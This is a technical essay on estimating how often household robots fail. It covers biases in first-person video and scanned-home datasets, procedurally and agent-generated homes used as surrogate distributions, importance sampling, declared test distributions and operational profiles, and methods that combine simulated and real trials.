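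The tester then has to decide what counts as one observation. If every frame counted, video at 30 frames per second would yield 1,800 observations of a glass that stands still for a minute. *Never Look Back* (2026) groups repeated sightings into "rest segments", each with a place, a start and an end, and opens a new segment only after several sightings show that the object has moved. Between sightings, the object's position is unknown.

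Segment counts also need to be divided by how often the camera views each place, because people look at some places far more than others. Suppose that in 1,000 sampled moments, the video shows the dining table 900 times and the bedside table 50 times. A glass is near the edge of the dining table in 9 of those moments and near the edge of the bedside table in 5. The rate is therefore 1% for the dining table and 10% for the bedside table, whereas the raw counts would make the dining table look nearly twice as risky.

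The division works only if people look at a place equally often whether or not the object is there. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) meets this condition in its benchmark, which places objects in ten scanned homes from HM3D at chosen frequencies and keeps the robot's route independent of the placements. But people at home look at a table because they have just put something on it. *EgoWitness* (2026), which tracks movable objects over up to seven days with six camera wearers, shows how unevenly sightings can be divided among people. One wearer accounts for 57% of the sightings of a liquor bottle, nearly all in one living room, and another for 2%.

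Next, the tester takes each pair of things that could matter together, such as a glass near the edge and a toddler in the room, and counts how often both occur. The number of possible pairs quickly becomes too large for any collection to cover. The labels in Dong and colleagues' corpus use 874 actions and 9,397 objects, which could form about 8.2 million tasks, but only 32,051 appear. Most of the missing tasks are absurd, such as ironing a cucumber, but others are merely uncommon, and the tester can't tell which are which from a count of zero.

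To fill such gaps, the tester fits a density, a smooth function that gives every scene some probability, including scenes that nobody recorded. But if a combination never occurs in n independent observations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. If 10,000 observations include no toddler near a badly placed glass, any rate from zero to about 3 in 10,000 is consistent with the data, and the tester's estimate depends on which function they chose.

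People who fit these functions also tend to clean the data first. *ATISS* (2021), which trains a network on rooms that designers drew on a computer, drops most rooms with fewer than 3 or more than 12 or 13 objects because they are rare. In some room types, it also drops objects that appear in fewer than 15 rooms. This helps the network learn what a normal room looks like, but it removes part of the tail that a failure estimate needs, including crowded rooms where a robot arm is likely to knock something over.

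Finally, the tester samples scenes with a program that draws a room, then the furniture given the room, then the small objects given the furniture, and discards arrangements in which two objects overlap. Plain testing needs only these samples, but importance sampling also needs the probability of each scene, which the tester has to compute from the fitted function. This calculation has to account for the discarded arrangements, because rejecting them makes the remaining scenes more probable. Neural networks trained on scans can also generate the samples, but for many of them the probability of a scene is hard to compute.

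### What HubEgo-100K leaves out

None of these steps corrects a biased sample. The published details of HubEgo-100K make its biases unusually easy to trace. Contributors recorded tasks that the company had named, and the company then evened out the hours across 56 task types. Fourteen of those types, including assembling flat-pack furniture and changing bulbs and batteries, have between 68 and 70 hours each. Amirian and colleagues state that the shares of hours do not reflect how often the tasks occur in the world.

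The four task types filed under daily chores (making the bed, sweeping, taking out the trash and feeding pets) account for about 11 of the 10,124 hours. Feeding pets has 48 minutes from 14 people, while pet-grooming salons have 318 hours. An estimate from these totals of how often a robot meets a cat in a kitchen would depend mostly on what the company asked for.

The company then removes stretches in which the contributor's hands are not doing the named task. By its own estimate, 96.9% of the remaining time is on task. It also cuts long stretches with no hands in view. These cuts remove moments such as the walk to answer the door and the time when a half-cleared table is left unattended, which is when a household robot may well arrive.

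These cuts make sense for training. *Ego Guidance* (2026), which Amirian and colleagues cite, kept only the Ego4D clips with a steady camera and a visible hand, 975 of 3,976 raw hours. Compared with training on robot data alone, adding the raw video made a policy worse and adding the selected clips made it better, though the differences were only one or two percentage points. A company that sells or releases video for training therefore has a reason to delete the parts a tester needs for counting.

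Privacy rules remove more footage. Software inspects one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text. When it flags a child, the company cuts the frame along with a five-second margin. The company also drops episodes in which a later check detects a minor, recordings in which faces fill much of the footage, and tasks that involve caring for another person. The released video has no sound, so a tester can't hear what people asked each other to do. The skill label "Human Interaction & Handoffs" covers 0.1 hours, or about six minutes, of the whole collection.

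There are good reasons to keep children out of a public video collection, but doing so leaves almost no scenes with a child in view, and the few that remain are the ones the software missed. A quick check of the data would not reveal the damage. In the earlier example of parents who move glasses away from the edge, deleting every scene with a toddler raises the share of scenes with a glass near the edge only from 1% to 1.05%, but it reduces the share with both a toddler and a glass near the edge from 1 in 20,000 to zero.

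Children just outside the frame cause a different error. Their parents may move the glasses because of them. The footage stays in the dataset but appears to show a childless home with careful adults.

RekaDaily-10k avoids several of these problems, since Reka keeps pauses and interruptions and releases the raw recordings. Its collectors may film other adults who agree to it, but must keep everyone else out of frame. They also earn money for each accepted hour, which gives them a reason to film when something is happening. Grauman and colleagues report a similar effect in Ego4D, which contains more of the active parts of people's days because batteries didn't last all day. Ego4D also leans towards cities and college towns and, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, towards time spent at home.

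First-person video has another gap that consent would not fix. The camera shows the wearer's hands but rarely the rest of the body. When a robot takes over the dishes, the person who used to wash them becomes a bystander, who may reach past the robot for a towel. In a home with one resident, hours of first-person video may contain no example of that person moving around someone else who is working.

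### One scan, one moment

A scan of a home records where everything was on one occasion, usually without people because they blur or get in the way. Having only one occasion hardly matters for walls and heavy furniture, but it means each table provides only one observation of where a glass might be. If each of Matterport3D's 90 houses had one dining table with a 1% chance of a glass near the edge, there would be about a 40% chance that no house showed one.

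Some scanned rooms are cluttered, even though owners may tidy before a scan. The eight ScanNet rooms chosen for a test in *Clutter Detection and Removal in 3D Scenes with View-Consistent Inpainting* (2023) ranged from almost no clutter to a great deal. Some objects on a round table had no labels, and some clutter in a closet had the wrong ones. A tester who counts labeled objects may mistake a messy room for a tidy one. Labeling a room properly took from 30 minutes to several hours, which the researchers judged impractical for thousands of rooms.

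Combining scans with video has limited value because the two rarely show the same moment. Ego4D has 491 hours of video from places that its researchers also scanned, but they made the scans at other times, and objects had often moved. When an object had moved, annotators had to draw a box in the scan where it would have been, but the scan still doesn't show what was around it in the video.

Long records of object positions are also scarce. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) reported that collections with object positions covered only a few hours, while those covering weeks had no object positions. It instead used several weeks of generated routines for five simulated households, each with 108 objects. The seven days of EgoWitness are longer than any collection with object positions that the paper had found, but data from six people can't show much about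 how households differ.

### What reweighting can repair

Survey researchers often have too many of one kind of person and too few of another, and they correct for it with weights. Let s be the share of a household type in the recordings and π its share in the population. Every observation from that type then gets the weight

w = π / s.

Suppose families with young children make up 25% of the homes where a robot will work but only 10% of the recorded homes. Their scenes get a weight of 2.5, and scenes from other homes get 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83. If toys lie on the floor in 30% of the families' scenes and 2% of the others, the overall share is 4.8% in the raw recordings. The weighted share is 9%, which is correct for this population. Weighting also makes the estimate somewhat noisier. If all the observations are independent, 10,000 of them give about the same precision as 8,000 from a well-balanced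 sample.

The same method can correct for country, type of housing, time of day or task if the dataset records the attribute and population figures exist. Censuses have figures for household size. Grauman and colleagues used a US government survey of how people spend their time to choose which activities Ego4D should cover, and a tester could use such a survey to weight activities. HubEgo-100K gives a time of day for nearly every episode. The afternoon accounts for 49% of its hours and the evening for 17%, so a tester could give dinner more weight.

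But the recordings often lack the attributes needed to weight them. HubEgo-100K has no information about contributors' ages or households, so nobody can weight it by household type. Reka removes capture times from the raw recordings to protect collectors, which is reasonable but prevents weighting by hour or season.

Very large weights also make the results depend heavily on a few recordings. The 48 minutes of pet feeding are about 0.05% of HubEgo-100K's household hours. If a time-use survey put the true share at 1%, each minute would need to count about 22 times, and the scenes would still show only the pets of 14 people. Weighting also assumes that the recorded families resemble unrecorded families of the same type, but families who accept a camera in the kitchen may differ from those who don't.

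The recordings act as the proposal Q, the population is P, and π/s is an importance weight. The proposal must be able to produce every scene that can go wrong. Missing scenes break this rule because a deleted scene has zero probability under Q, so no weight can correct for its absence.

Giving more weight to families with toddlers makes this problem worse in one respect, because it multiplies the footage left from their homes after the cuts, which shows toys on the floor but no toddlers. Suppose a robot fails in 1 of 100 scenes with a toddler within reach, which make up 5% of its work, and in 1 of 10,000 other scenes. Its true failure probability is about 6 in 10,000, but footage without toddlers gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, however the tester weights the households.

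More footage doesn't change this either. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) assembled a million hours of human activity from first-person and third-person cameras. A collection that large would give very precise estimates for ordinary clutter. If it went through the same filters as HubEgo-100K, its estimate for children would be just as precise, but as wrong as HubEgo-100K's.

Some scenes are missing because nobody filmed them. For example, people aren't usually wearing a camera when a pan catches fire. Other scenes were filmed, but somebody deleted the video. A company could still recover part of that information without releasing any pictures, by publishing how many seconds of video its software flagged as showing children, broken down by room and hour. A tester would then know roughly how often a child was in view in the filmed kitchens, but not whether the child was reaching for a glass.

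## Using generated homes as a stand-in distribution

A program that generates homes can produce scenes that nobody filmed or that a company deleted. Its output follows a surrogate distribution, S, which a tester uses in place of the unknown base distribution P.

Generators supply much of what recordings lack. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) generated 10,000 houses in an hour on a workstation with four graphics processors, whereas Matterport3D has 90 scanned houses. A generator also sets exact values for things a camera can't detect, such as the weight of a mug. The tester can run the robot in a kitchen, move one glass by a centimeter, and run it again.

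Some generators also allow exact weights for importance sampling. A generator makes random choices, and in some programs the code specifies the probability of each choice. If those choices yield a probability S(x) for every scene x, the tester can change their probabilities to produce more scenes where the robot is likely to fail, then weight each result by S(x)/Q(x), where Q(x) is the scene's probability after the change.

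The surrogate only has to match real homes in the features that affect whether the robot fails. Wallpaper, for example, matters only if it changes what the robot does. If failures depended only on the positions of glasses, a generator that matched the real distribution of those positions would give the right failure probability, even if its houses were otherwise unrealistic.

### How the programs build a home

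ProcTHOR generates homes using rules with hand-set probabilities. It picks one of 16 room specifications, such as a house with a bedroom, a bathroom, a kitchen and a living room, then draws the dimensions and divides the floor into rooms. It connects a kitchen to a living room with an open passage (probability 0.375), a door frame (0.375) or a door (0.25). It then adds furniture, followed by windows and pictures, and finally small objects on top of the furniture. Each type of floor-standing object has a score from 0 to 3 for how likely it is to appear in each type of room. It places things that belong together, such as a table and its chairs, as a group, and if any two objects in a group overlap, it draws that group's objects again.

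Some of these numbers are rough guesses. Deitke and colleagues based the minimum and average ceiling heights on typical American apartments, but their formula gives an average of 3.3 meters, well above the usual 2.4 to 2.7 meters.

Raistrick, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Infinigen Indoors*, use a search instead. The user writes down what a good room looks like, for example that chairs stand symmetrically around the table and that there are as many knives as forks. The program turns departures from these wishes into a penalty. It then proposes random changes, such as adding a chair or sliding a plate. A change that lowers the penalty always goes through, and one that raises it by d goes through with probability

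exp(−d/τ),

where τ, the "temperature", falls from 0.25 to 0.001 during the search. At the start, a change that raises the penalty by 0.1 has a 67% chance of going through. By the end it has practically none, so the finished rooms are close to what the user wished for.

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) combines the kitchen layouts of 50 American homes for sale on the property website Zillow with 50 styles of appliances, fixtures and surfaces designed by the researchers, making 2,500 kitchens. A language model proposed 60 kitchen activities and outlined tasks for each, which the researchers then programmed. The tasks are things people might ask a robot to do, but there are no figures for how often they would ask.

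Other generators learn from example rooms. An autoregressive network such as ATISS adds one object at a time, choosing each based on what is already there. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a layout remains. In principle both could learn the frequencies of real homes from scans, but many learn from 3D-FRONT, a large collection of rooms that designers laid out on a computer. *PARSE* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 6.9 objects per scene in 3D-FRONT. *HSM* (Pun, Tam and colleagues, 2025) notes that no large collection covers both furniture and the small objects on it, which makes it hard to train a network to arrange a cluttered table.

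Language models offer a way around this shortage because they were trained on text about many rooms, and often on images of them. In Holodeck, a language model specifies relations between objects, and a solver looks for positions that satisfy them. In SAGE, an agent (a language model that calls software tools) adds objects while other programs check the room's appearance and physics.

*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. A designer proposes changes, a critic scores the result, and an orchestrator decides whether to accept it, ask for another attempt or go back to an earlier version. The agents furnish the room first and then fill its shelves and tables. Everything settles under gravity in a physics simulator, and the program removes whatever falls over or drops to the floor.

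*SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026), released in October, gets its furniture arrangements from an image generator. A language model that can read images divides the room into areas, such as one for sleeping and one for working, and a diffusion model draws a picture of each. Software estimates where the furniture in each picture would stand in three dimensions. It then separates overlapping pieces and restores relations visible in the picture, such as a chair facing its desk.

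### The probability of a generated scene

RoboCasa365 has the simplest room probabilities of these programs. If the tester draws layouts and styles uniformly, each kitchen has a probability of exactly 1 in 2,500. That probability is unrelated to how common such kitchens are in real homes.

For a program like ProcTHOR, the tester can multiply the probabilities of all the choices that led to a scene. Redrawing complicates this. Let R(x) be the product for an arrangement x, and Z the share of proposed arrangements that have no overlap. An arrangement that passes the check then has the probability

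S(x) = R(x)/Z.

If half of the proposed arrangements are rejected because furniture overlaps, the probability of each remaining arrangement is twice the product of its choice probabilities. ProcTHOR redraws each furniture group separately, so every group needs its own Z, which the tester can estimate by counting how many proposals are accepted. Different sequences of choices can also produce the same room, such as placing the sofa before or after the bookcase, so S(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that produce x.

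An autoregressive network gives the probability of each object given the earlier ones, and the product of these is the exact probability of placing the objects in one particular order. The probability of the finished layout is the sum over all possible orders, and ten different objects have about 3.6 million. For a diffusion model, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every path from noise to the finished layout. Approximations are slow, and any error in them carries over to the importance weight.

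Infinigen Indoors has no usable formula for the probability of a scene. With suitable moves and a fixed temperature τ, its search would eventually produce scenes in proportion to exp(−penalty/τ). But the temperature falls and the search stops, so the probability of a room depends on every path the search could have taken to reach it. This probability is even harder to calculate when agents generate the rooms, because many different conversations, images and corrections can lead to the same room.

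Importance sampling can still work with all of these programs, because the tester can weight the random inputs instead of the scenes. Every generator is in effect a function g that turns a list of random draws, u, into a scene g(u). The failure probability under the surrogate is

p_S = Σ S(u) f(g(u)),

where S(u) is the ordinary probability of the draws and f is again the chance of failure in a scene. If the tester draws u from a tilted distribution Q(u), each failure counts S(u)/Q(u), and Q cancels just as it did for scenes. The probability of the finished scene never enters the calculation. Redraws only make the list u longer.

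Draws that the tester doesn't change have the same probability under S and Q, so they cancel out of the weight. If a single draw decides whether a glass goes near the table edge, raising its chance from 1% to 50% gives the same two weights as in the original glass example, whatever the rest of the program does. O'Kelly's team used this approach for highway driving when they tilted the distribution of network weights for their imitated drivers.

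Importance sampling also works when an agent generates the scenes. A tester could write a list of room descriptions, use "a dining room after a party" ten times as often as it occurs in the surrogate distribution, and count each failure in those rooms as a tenth of a failure. The agent's randomness cancels out of the weights as long as nobody updates the language model during the test.

The tester does need access to a few meaningful draws. Tilting the seed, the number that starts a program's random sequence, achieves nothing, because seeds 41 and 42 give unrelated homes and the cross-entropy method has no pattern to follow. The starting noise of a diffusion model has too many numbers. If it consists of 10,000 values from a bell curve and the tester shifts each by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the average squared weight is

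exp(10,000 × 0.05²) = exp(25),

or about 70 billion, compared with 1 for plain testing.

Generating the rooms can also take a long time. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 2.7 minutes per room for SceneBloom and 74 minutes for SAGE, each on one high-end graphics processor. If each of the 15,000 rollouts in the glass example used a new room, generation would take 28 days with SceneBloom and about two years with SAGE. Using more processors or reusing rooms would shorten this, though repeated rollouts in one room add less information.

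Importance sampling is only worthwhile when failures are rare. Nasiriany and colleagues tested four policies in RoboCasa365, and the best completed 20% of the tasks on average. When failures are that common, a tester can measure the failure rate with a few dozen ordinary rollouts.

### How close the layouts are to real rooms

Exact weights give the correct failure probability for generated homes. Whether that probability also holds for real homes depends on how well the generated homes match them, which few researchers have measured.

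An early comparison found large differences between generated and scanned homes. Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, counted about 75 objects in an average ProcTHOR house and 328 in an average scanned home from HM3D. They also ranked pairs of 28 common objects by how often the two stood within a meter of each other. The rank correlation between ProcTHOR and the scans was 0.08, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their own collection, HSSD-200, has 211 houses, mostly real ones that estate agents had re-created in design software. These houses had about as many objects as the scans, but their correlation with the scans was still only 0.22.

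SceneBloom's evaluation compares whole distributions of rooms. Liu and colleagues describe each room by a list of numbers, based on how many pieces of furniture it has and where they stand relative to a central piece, such as the bed in a bedroom. They then calculate the squared maximum mean discrepancy between generated and real rooms. Let x and x′ be two generated rooms and y and y′ two real ones. The discrepancy is

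MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where k measures how similar two rooms are:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers, and σ is the median distance between real rooms. The similarity is 1 for two rooms with identical lists and approaches 0 as the distance grows. If generated and real rooms follow the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. An estimate from a limited number of rooms can fall slightly below zero by chance.

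Liu's team used two sets of real rooms, one from Matterport3D and one from Scan2CAD, which matches furniture models to ScanNet's scans. As a control, they repeatedly took ten real rooms from held-out buildings or spaces and compared them with the rest. SceneWeaver, in the table below, is another agent-based generator.

| Rooms tested | Discrepancy from Matterport3D | Discrepancy from Scan2CAD |
|---|---|---|
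| Held-out real rooms (median) | −0.001 | 0.014 |
| SceneBloom | 0.176 | 0.134 |
| SceneWeaver | 0.201 | 0.180 |
| SAGE | 0.219 | 0.225 |
| Holodeck | 0.251 | 0.234 |

With both sets, the gap between the best generator and real rooms is larger than the gap between the best and worst generators' scores. The ranking of the generators is less certain because each contributed only 30 rooms, from prompts as short as "a bedroom". Holodeck and SceneWeaver also ran on the same small language model as SceneBloom, and those two might do better with a larger one.

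Part of SceneBloom's lead comes from example rooms that it looks up before planning a new one. Without them, its discrepancy from Scan2CAD rises to 0.217, about the same as SAGE's. For the bedrooms, dining rooms and living rooms in this test, the examples came from 3D-FRONT, so SceneBloom got closer to real rooms by imitating rooms that designers had made.

The measure covers only the types and positions of large furniture, so a generator could have a discrepancy of zero and still put every glass in the wrong place. We also can't convert a discrepancy of 0.176 into an error in a failure probability, since a robot may fail because of things the measure leaves out.

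### Looking real, training well and occurring at the right rate

Developers often call a generator realistic because people say its rooms look real. Pfaff and colleagues showed 205 people pairs of rooms, one from SceneSmith and one from another generator. On average, participants judged SceneSmith's room more realistic 92% of the time. These pairs included no real rooms, so the figure doesn't show that anyone would mistake SceneSmith's rooms for real ones.

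Even a comparison with real rooms would not show a tester whether things occur as often in the generated rooms as in real ones, because raters look at only one or two rooms at a time and cannot judge frequency from those. Every rater could find a thousand generated dining rooms convincing whether none or half of them had a glass near the edge of the table.

Another common test is whether a policy trained in generated homes does well in real ones, and SceneBloom passes it. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to find objects such as beds and chairs, then ran it in 36 scanned homes not used in training. It succeeded in 35.3% of searches after training in SceneBloom's houses, compared with 33.0% after training in an equal number of real scans and 29.7% with no training. The first two figures are averages over training sets of 40, 80 and 120 houses.

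In 2023, policies trained on scans still did much better. In Khanna and colleagues' tests in HM3D homes, a policy trained on scans from the same collection succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 19% for one trained on 122 HSSD-200 houses and 13% for one trained on 10,000 ProcTHOR houses. A policy trained on only 122 ProcTHOR houses succeeded 9% of the time, so making the collection 80 times larger helped less than making the houses more realistic. The two studies used different kinds of policy, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

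SceneBloom's houses may train a policy well partly because they are easier than real homes. During training, the policy ended 92% of its searches by itself in the generated houses, compared with 75% in the scans, where more searches ran out of time. This gave it more complete searches to learn from.

For a separate experiment, Liu's team generated single rooms and measured how often the target was still out of sight after the robot had turned all the way around. This happened in 0.8% of searches in those rooms and 59% of searches in real homes. Adding tall wardrobes to the generated rooms raised the share to 16% and improved the trained policy slightly. A tester who used the original rooms as a stand-in for real homes would almost never see the robot search behind anything.

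A training set can over-represent the scenes the policy learns most from, much as a proposal distribution over-represents dangerous scenes. This imbalance doesn't need to be corrected for training, but it must be corrected when estimating failures.

The rate can depend heavily on details of a program, as the glass shows. Suppose a glass with a radius of 4 centimeters stands less than 2 centimeters from the edge on 1% of real tables. A program that places it uniformly at random on a square table 80 centimeters wide puts it that close 11% of the time. In PARSE, Bai and colleagues place objects at random after narrowing the allowed area with relations taken from photographs.

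SceneBloom keeps a small object only if its base lies inside a rectangle set back from the edge. If that margin is 2 centimeters or more, the rate is zero.

SceneSmith's rate depends partly on artificial noise. Pfaff and colleagues noticed that their agents tended to choose round numbers, such as exactly 1 meter from a wall or a turn of exactly 90 degrees. To make rooms look less precise, they added random shifts with a standard deviation of 3 centimeters for furniture and 1 centimeter for small objects. If an agent aims to leave 5 centimeters between the glass and the edge, and the standard deviation is 1 centimeter, the gap will be less than 2 centimeters in about 0.13% of cases. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 centimeters raises the share to 6.7%, about fifty times as much, even though both settings could look natural to a rater.

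Generators are also often designed to leave out hazards. One of the example rules for Infinigen Indoors keeps vases from overhanging, and SceneSmith deletes objects that fall. These rules help make a room believable, but like the cuts to household video, they can give a dangerous scene zero probability. SceneSmith also has a tool that can scatter toys on a floor or pile dirty dishes in a sink, but how often such messes appear depends on the prompts and the agents' choices.

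Pfaff's team has tested robot policies in such homes. For each of four tasks, a language model wrote 25 varied room descriptions, and SceneSmith built the rooms. One policy succeeded in 16 of the 100 rooms, and a deliberately worsened version succeeded in 12. That difference is small enough to be chance. More rooms would make the comparison more precise, but the success rate would still be an average over rooms chosen for variety, in which an unusual room can count as much as a common one.

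### Correcting a generator with measured rates

A tester who has measured a rate in real homes can reweight a generator's scenes the same way as recordings. If video shows a glass near the edge on 1% of tables and the generator puts one there 10.8% of the time, scenes with a glass near the edge get a weight of 1/10.8, or about 0.09, and the others get 99/89.2, or about 1.11. If the generator is rule-based, the tester can instead change the setting that controls how often a glass is placed near the edge.

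This corrects the rate for the glass but leaves everything else at the generator's rates, including how often conditions occur together. If the generator chooses lighting and glass positions independently, but people leave most of those glasses there in the evening, the test will have too few of them in dim light, where the robot may be most likely to knock them over.

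## Declaring a test distribution and reporting results under it

Correcting a generator one measured rate at a time has no natural end, because some combination of conditions always remains unmeasured. A tester can also stop claiming to match real homes. The tester then chooses a distribution, publishes it, and reports how often the robot fails in scenes drawn from it. If D is this declared distribution, the reported figure is

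p_D = Σ D(x) f(x),

the same sum as before with D in place of P. The program behind D may be the same home generator that somebody else uses as a surrogate. A surrogate ought to resemble ordinary use, whereas D only has to match its published description.

### The case for declaring

Anyone who has the policy and the published program for D can check a failure probability under D by running the policy on fresh scenes and seeing whether the failure rate matches within sampling error. Nobody can check a failure rate for "homes" this way while P is unknown. Importance sampling works as it does with a surrogate, weighting each scene drawn from Q by D/Q.

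Declaring D also makes policies comparable. If two policies run in the same 10,000 scenes, neither can do better by getting easier ones. Developers probably need such comparisons more often than they need a rate for real homes, for example to check whether an update made the robot clumsier.

A realistic test distribution can make policies harder to compare. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute made its tasks hard enough that about half of all attempts would succeed, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. The team considers its relative success rates more important than its absolute ones, which it could raise or lower just by changing the range of starting conditions. The tester has at least measured the ranking under D, though it may not hold under P.

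Someone has to choose what share of the tables in a test have a glass near the edge, whatever the test claims to represent. Declaring the test distribution D lets other people see that number and object to it.

### The operational profile

Software engineers have worked with declared distributions since the 1980s. An operational profile lists everything a program does and how often people use each function. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the idea to a 1987 book he co-wrote, which introduced it to make testing and the resulting reliability figures as realistic as possible. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives an example for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project.

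| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice calls (five kinds) | 0.74 |
| Fax calls | 0.15 |
| Entering phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Auditing the number database | 0.009 |
| Adding a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Deleting a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recovering from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Fax calls got 15% of the test cases because they made up 15% of use. Critical functions got extra attention, however rare they were.

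Suppose the program fails half the time when it recovers from a hardware failure and never fails otherwise. Under the profile, its failure probability is 0.5 × 0.000001, or 1 in 2 million. If the tester instead divides the test cases equally among the 11 operations, the failure probability is 0.5/11, or 1 in 22. Each figure is correct for its distribution, but they differ by a factor of about 90,000.

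Musa ranks projects on five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, teams divide their testing equally among functions, apart from the critical ones. At the next, they use a profile and fill in estimates where they lack field data. At the highest, they measure how customers use the product and correct the profile for the next release. Most of the robot tests described below are at the lowest level of this scale.

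*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It follows Musa in defining the probability of failure on demand by combining how often each request occurs with a check for failure, and it warns that a test profile unlike real use can bias the result.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to adapt a worst-case reliability bound to a new profile, using the change in how often each segment of the program's code runs. This helps little with a neural network, which runs much the same code whether or not a glass is near the edge of a table.

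### How many rollouts stand behind a rate

A rate estimated under D is still imprecise if it comes from few rollouts, and robot researchers often run few. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that only 70 of 113 such papers state how many real trials their main result comes from.

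With 10 trials, the 95% interval on a success rate near one half extends about 30 percentage points each way, as *RoboLab* (2026) calculates for its own benchmark. With 100 trials, the interval extends about 10 points each way. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a policy that succeeds in 20 of 20 trials has a lower bound of 83.2% on its success rate, so it could still fail about one time in six. The paper also reports that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

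Household robots need much lower failure rates than these. An evaluator needs about 3,000 rollouts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000 scenes. The rollouts also have to be independent, and they may not be if they use the same table, have the same operator or take place on the same afternoon.

Sequential tests can save testers some effort by letting them check results as they come in and stop early without invalidating the statistics. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends these tests to partial-credit scores, which contain more information per trial than pass-or-fail scores.

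None of these intervals covers the difference between D and a real kitchen.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Real trials are slow, and simulated ones can be wrong. SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combines the two. It starts from a distribution of real test environments, D_env, which can cover objects, tasks, lighting and positions. The tester draws n + N environments from it, builds a copy of each in a simulator, and runs the policy in every copy. In n of the environments, picked at random, the tester also runs the real robot. Let Yᵢ be the real score in environment i and Sᵢ the simulated one. The estimate of the average real score is

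μ̂ = (1/(n + N)) Σ Sᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all environments and the second only over the n with real trials. If the policy averages 0.80 in simulation, but the real robot does 0.10 worse than its simulated copy in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.70.

The second term corrects the simulator's average error, however large it is. The estimate's precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. If real and simulated scores rise and fall together, their differences vary little, and a few real trials are enough to estimate the correction precisely. Badithela and colleagues turn the estimate into a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits.

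The SureSim experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on doing the same with other objects. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. With 60 paired evaluations and 700 additional simulations, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. SureSim saved over 25% of the hardware effort needed to reach that width without simulation. For a more general policy, where real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. In a third test the correlation was about zero, and SureSim saved nothing.

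The guarantee holds only if the tester drew all the environments independently from the distribution of interest. A valid interval for toy kitchen items on a laboratory table therefore doesn't apply to real kitchens. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they use their 120 objects as a substitute for the real distribution, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

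Their experiment met the assumption only approximately, because most of the additional simulated objects had no real counterpart. The team took them from the RoboCasa simulator's library and filtered out those unlike anything in the real set. Suppose the remaining library objects are still slightly easier to grasp and raise the simulated score by 0.05. With 700 of the 760 simulations using them, the estimate would be 0.046 too high. The paired trials can't correct this error because none of them involve the library's objects, and more simulation would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

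SureSim also helps less with rare failures. Even if simulation and reality agree in all 60 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to about 5% of environments, at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to evaluate a policy that succeeds two times in three, but far too coarse for a robot that should break at most one glass in 10,000.

### Importance sampling with a uniform target

When failures are rare, a tester can combine a declared distribution with importance sampling. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this for a walking robot and a robot arm in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They train a small network on past rollouts to score how likely each situation is to end in failure. They use the scores first to guide the collection of training data and then to choose test scenes.

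The walking robot is a simulated four-legged Go2 that crosses ground with bumps and hollows. Each bump has a distance ahead, a sideways offset, a radius and a height between −10 and 10 centimeters. Each of these takes one of ten values, which gives 10,000 possible bumps. The target distribution D makes all of them equally likely at every step, while the proposal Q favors those with high risk scores. The weight of each failure is the product of the D/Q ratios along the walk.

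Across about 120,000 rollouts, the weighted failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy and 1.47 in 10,000 for the final version. Plain testing with that many rollouts would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy. The tilted test produced at least 681, the number of cases where the original failed and the final version succeeded.

For the real arm, which puts a banana on a plate, D is uniform over 10,000 randomly generated starting arrangements. Fifty weighted trials gave failure rates of 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2 to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved one (1.3 to 6.6%). The weights were very uneven. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

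(Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ²,

which equals the number of trials when all weights are the same. Here it was 12.4, so by this rough measure the 50 trials were worth about 12 equally weighted ones. The measure ignores outcomes, though, and can be too pessimistic when the failures have small weights.

Reusing the risk scores to choose test scenes can hide failures, because the same scores decide whether the improved system switches from the original policy to a specially trained one. If the network wrongly scores a dangerous arrangement as safe, the original policy handles it, and the test will rarely include it. The proposal distribution keeps a small uniform share, so the estimate remains unbiased, but 50 trials could easily include no such arrangement.

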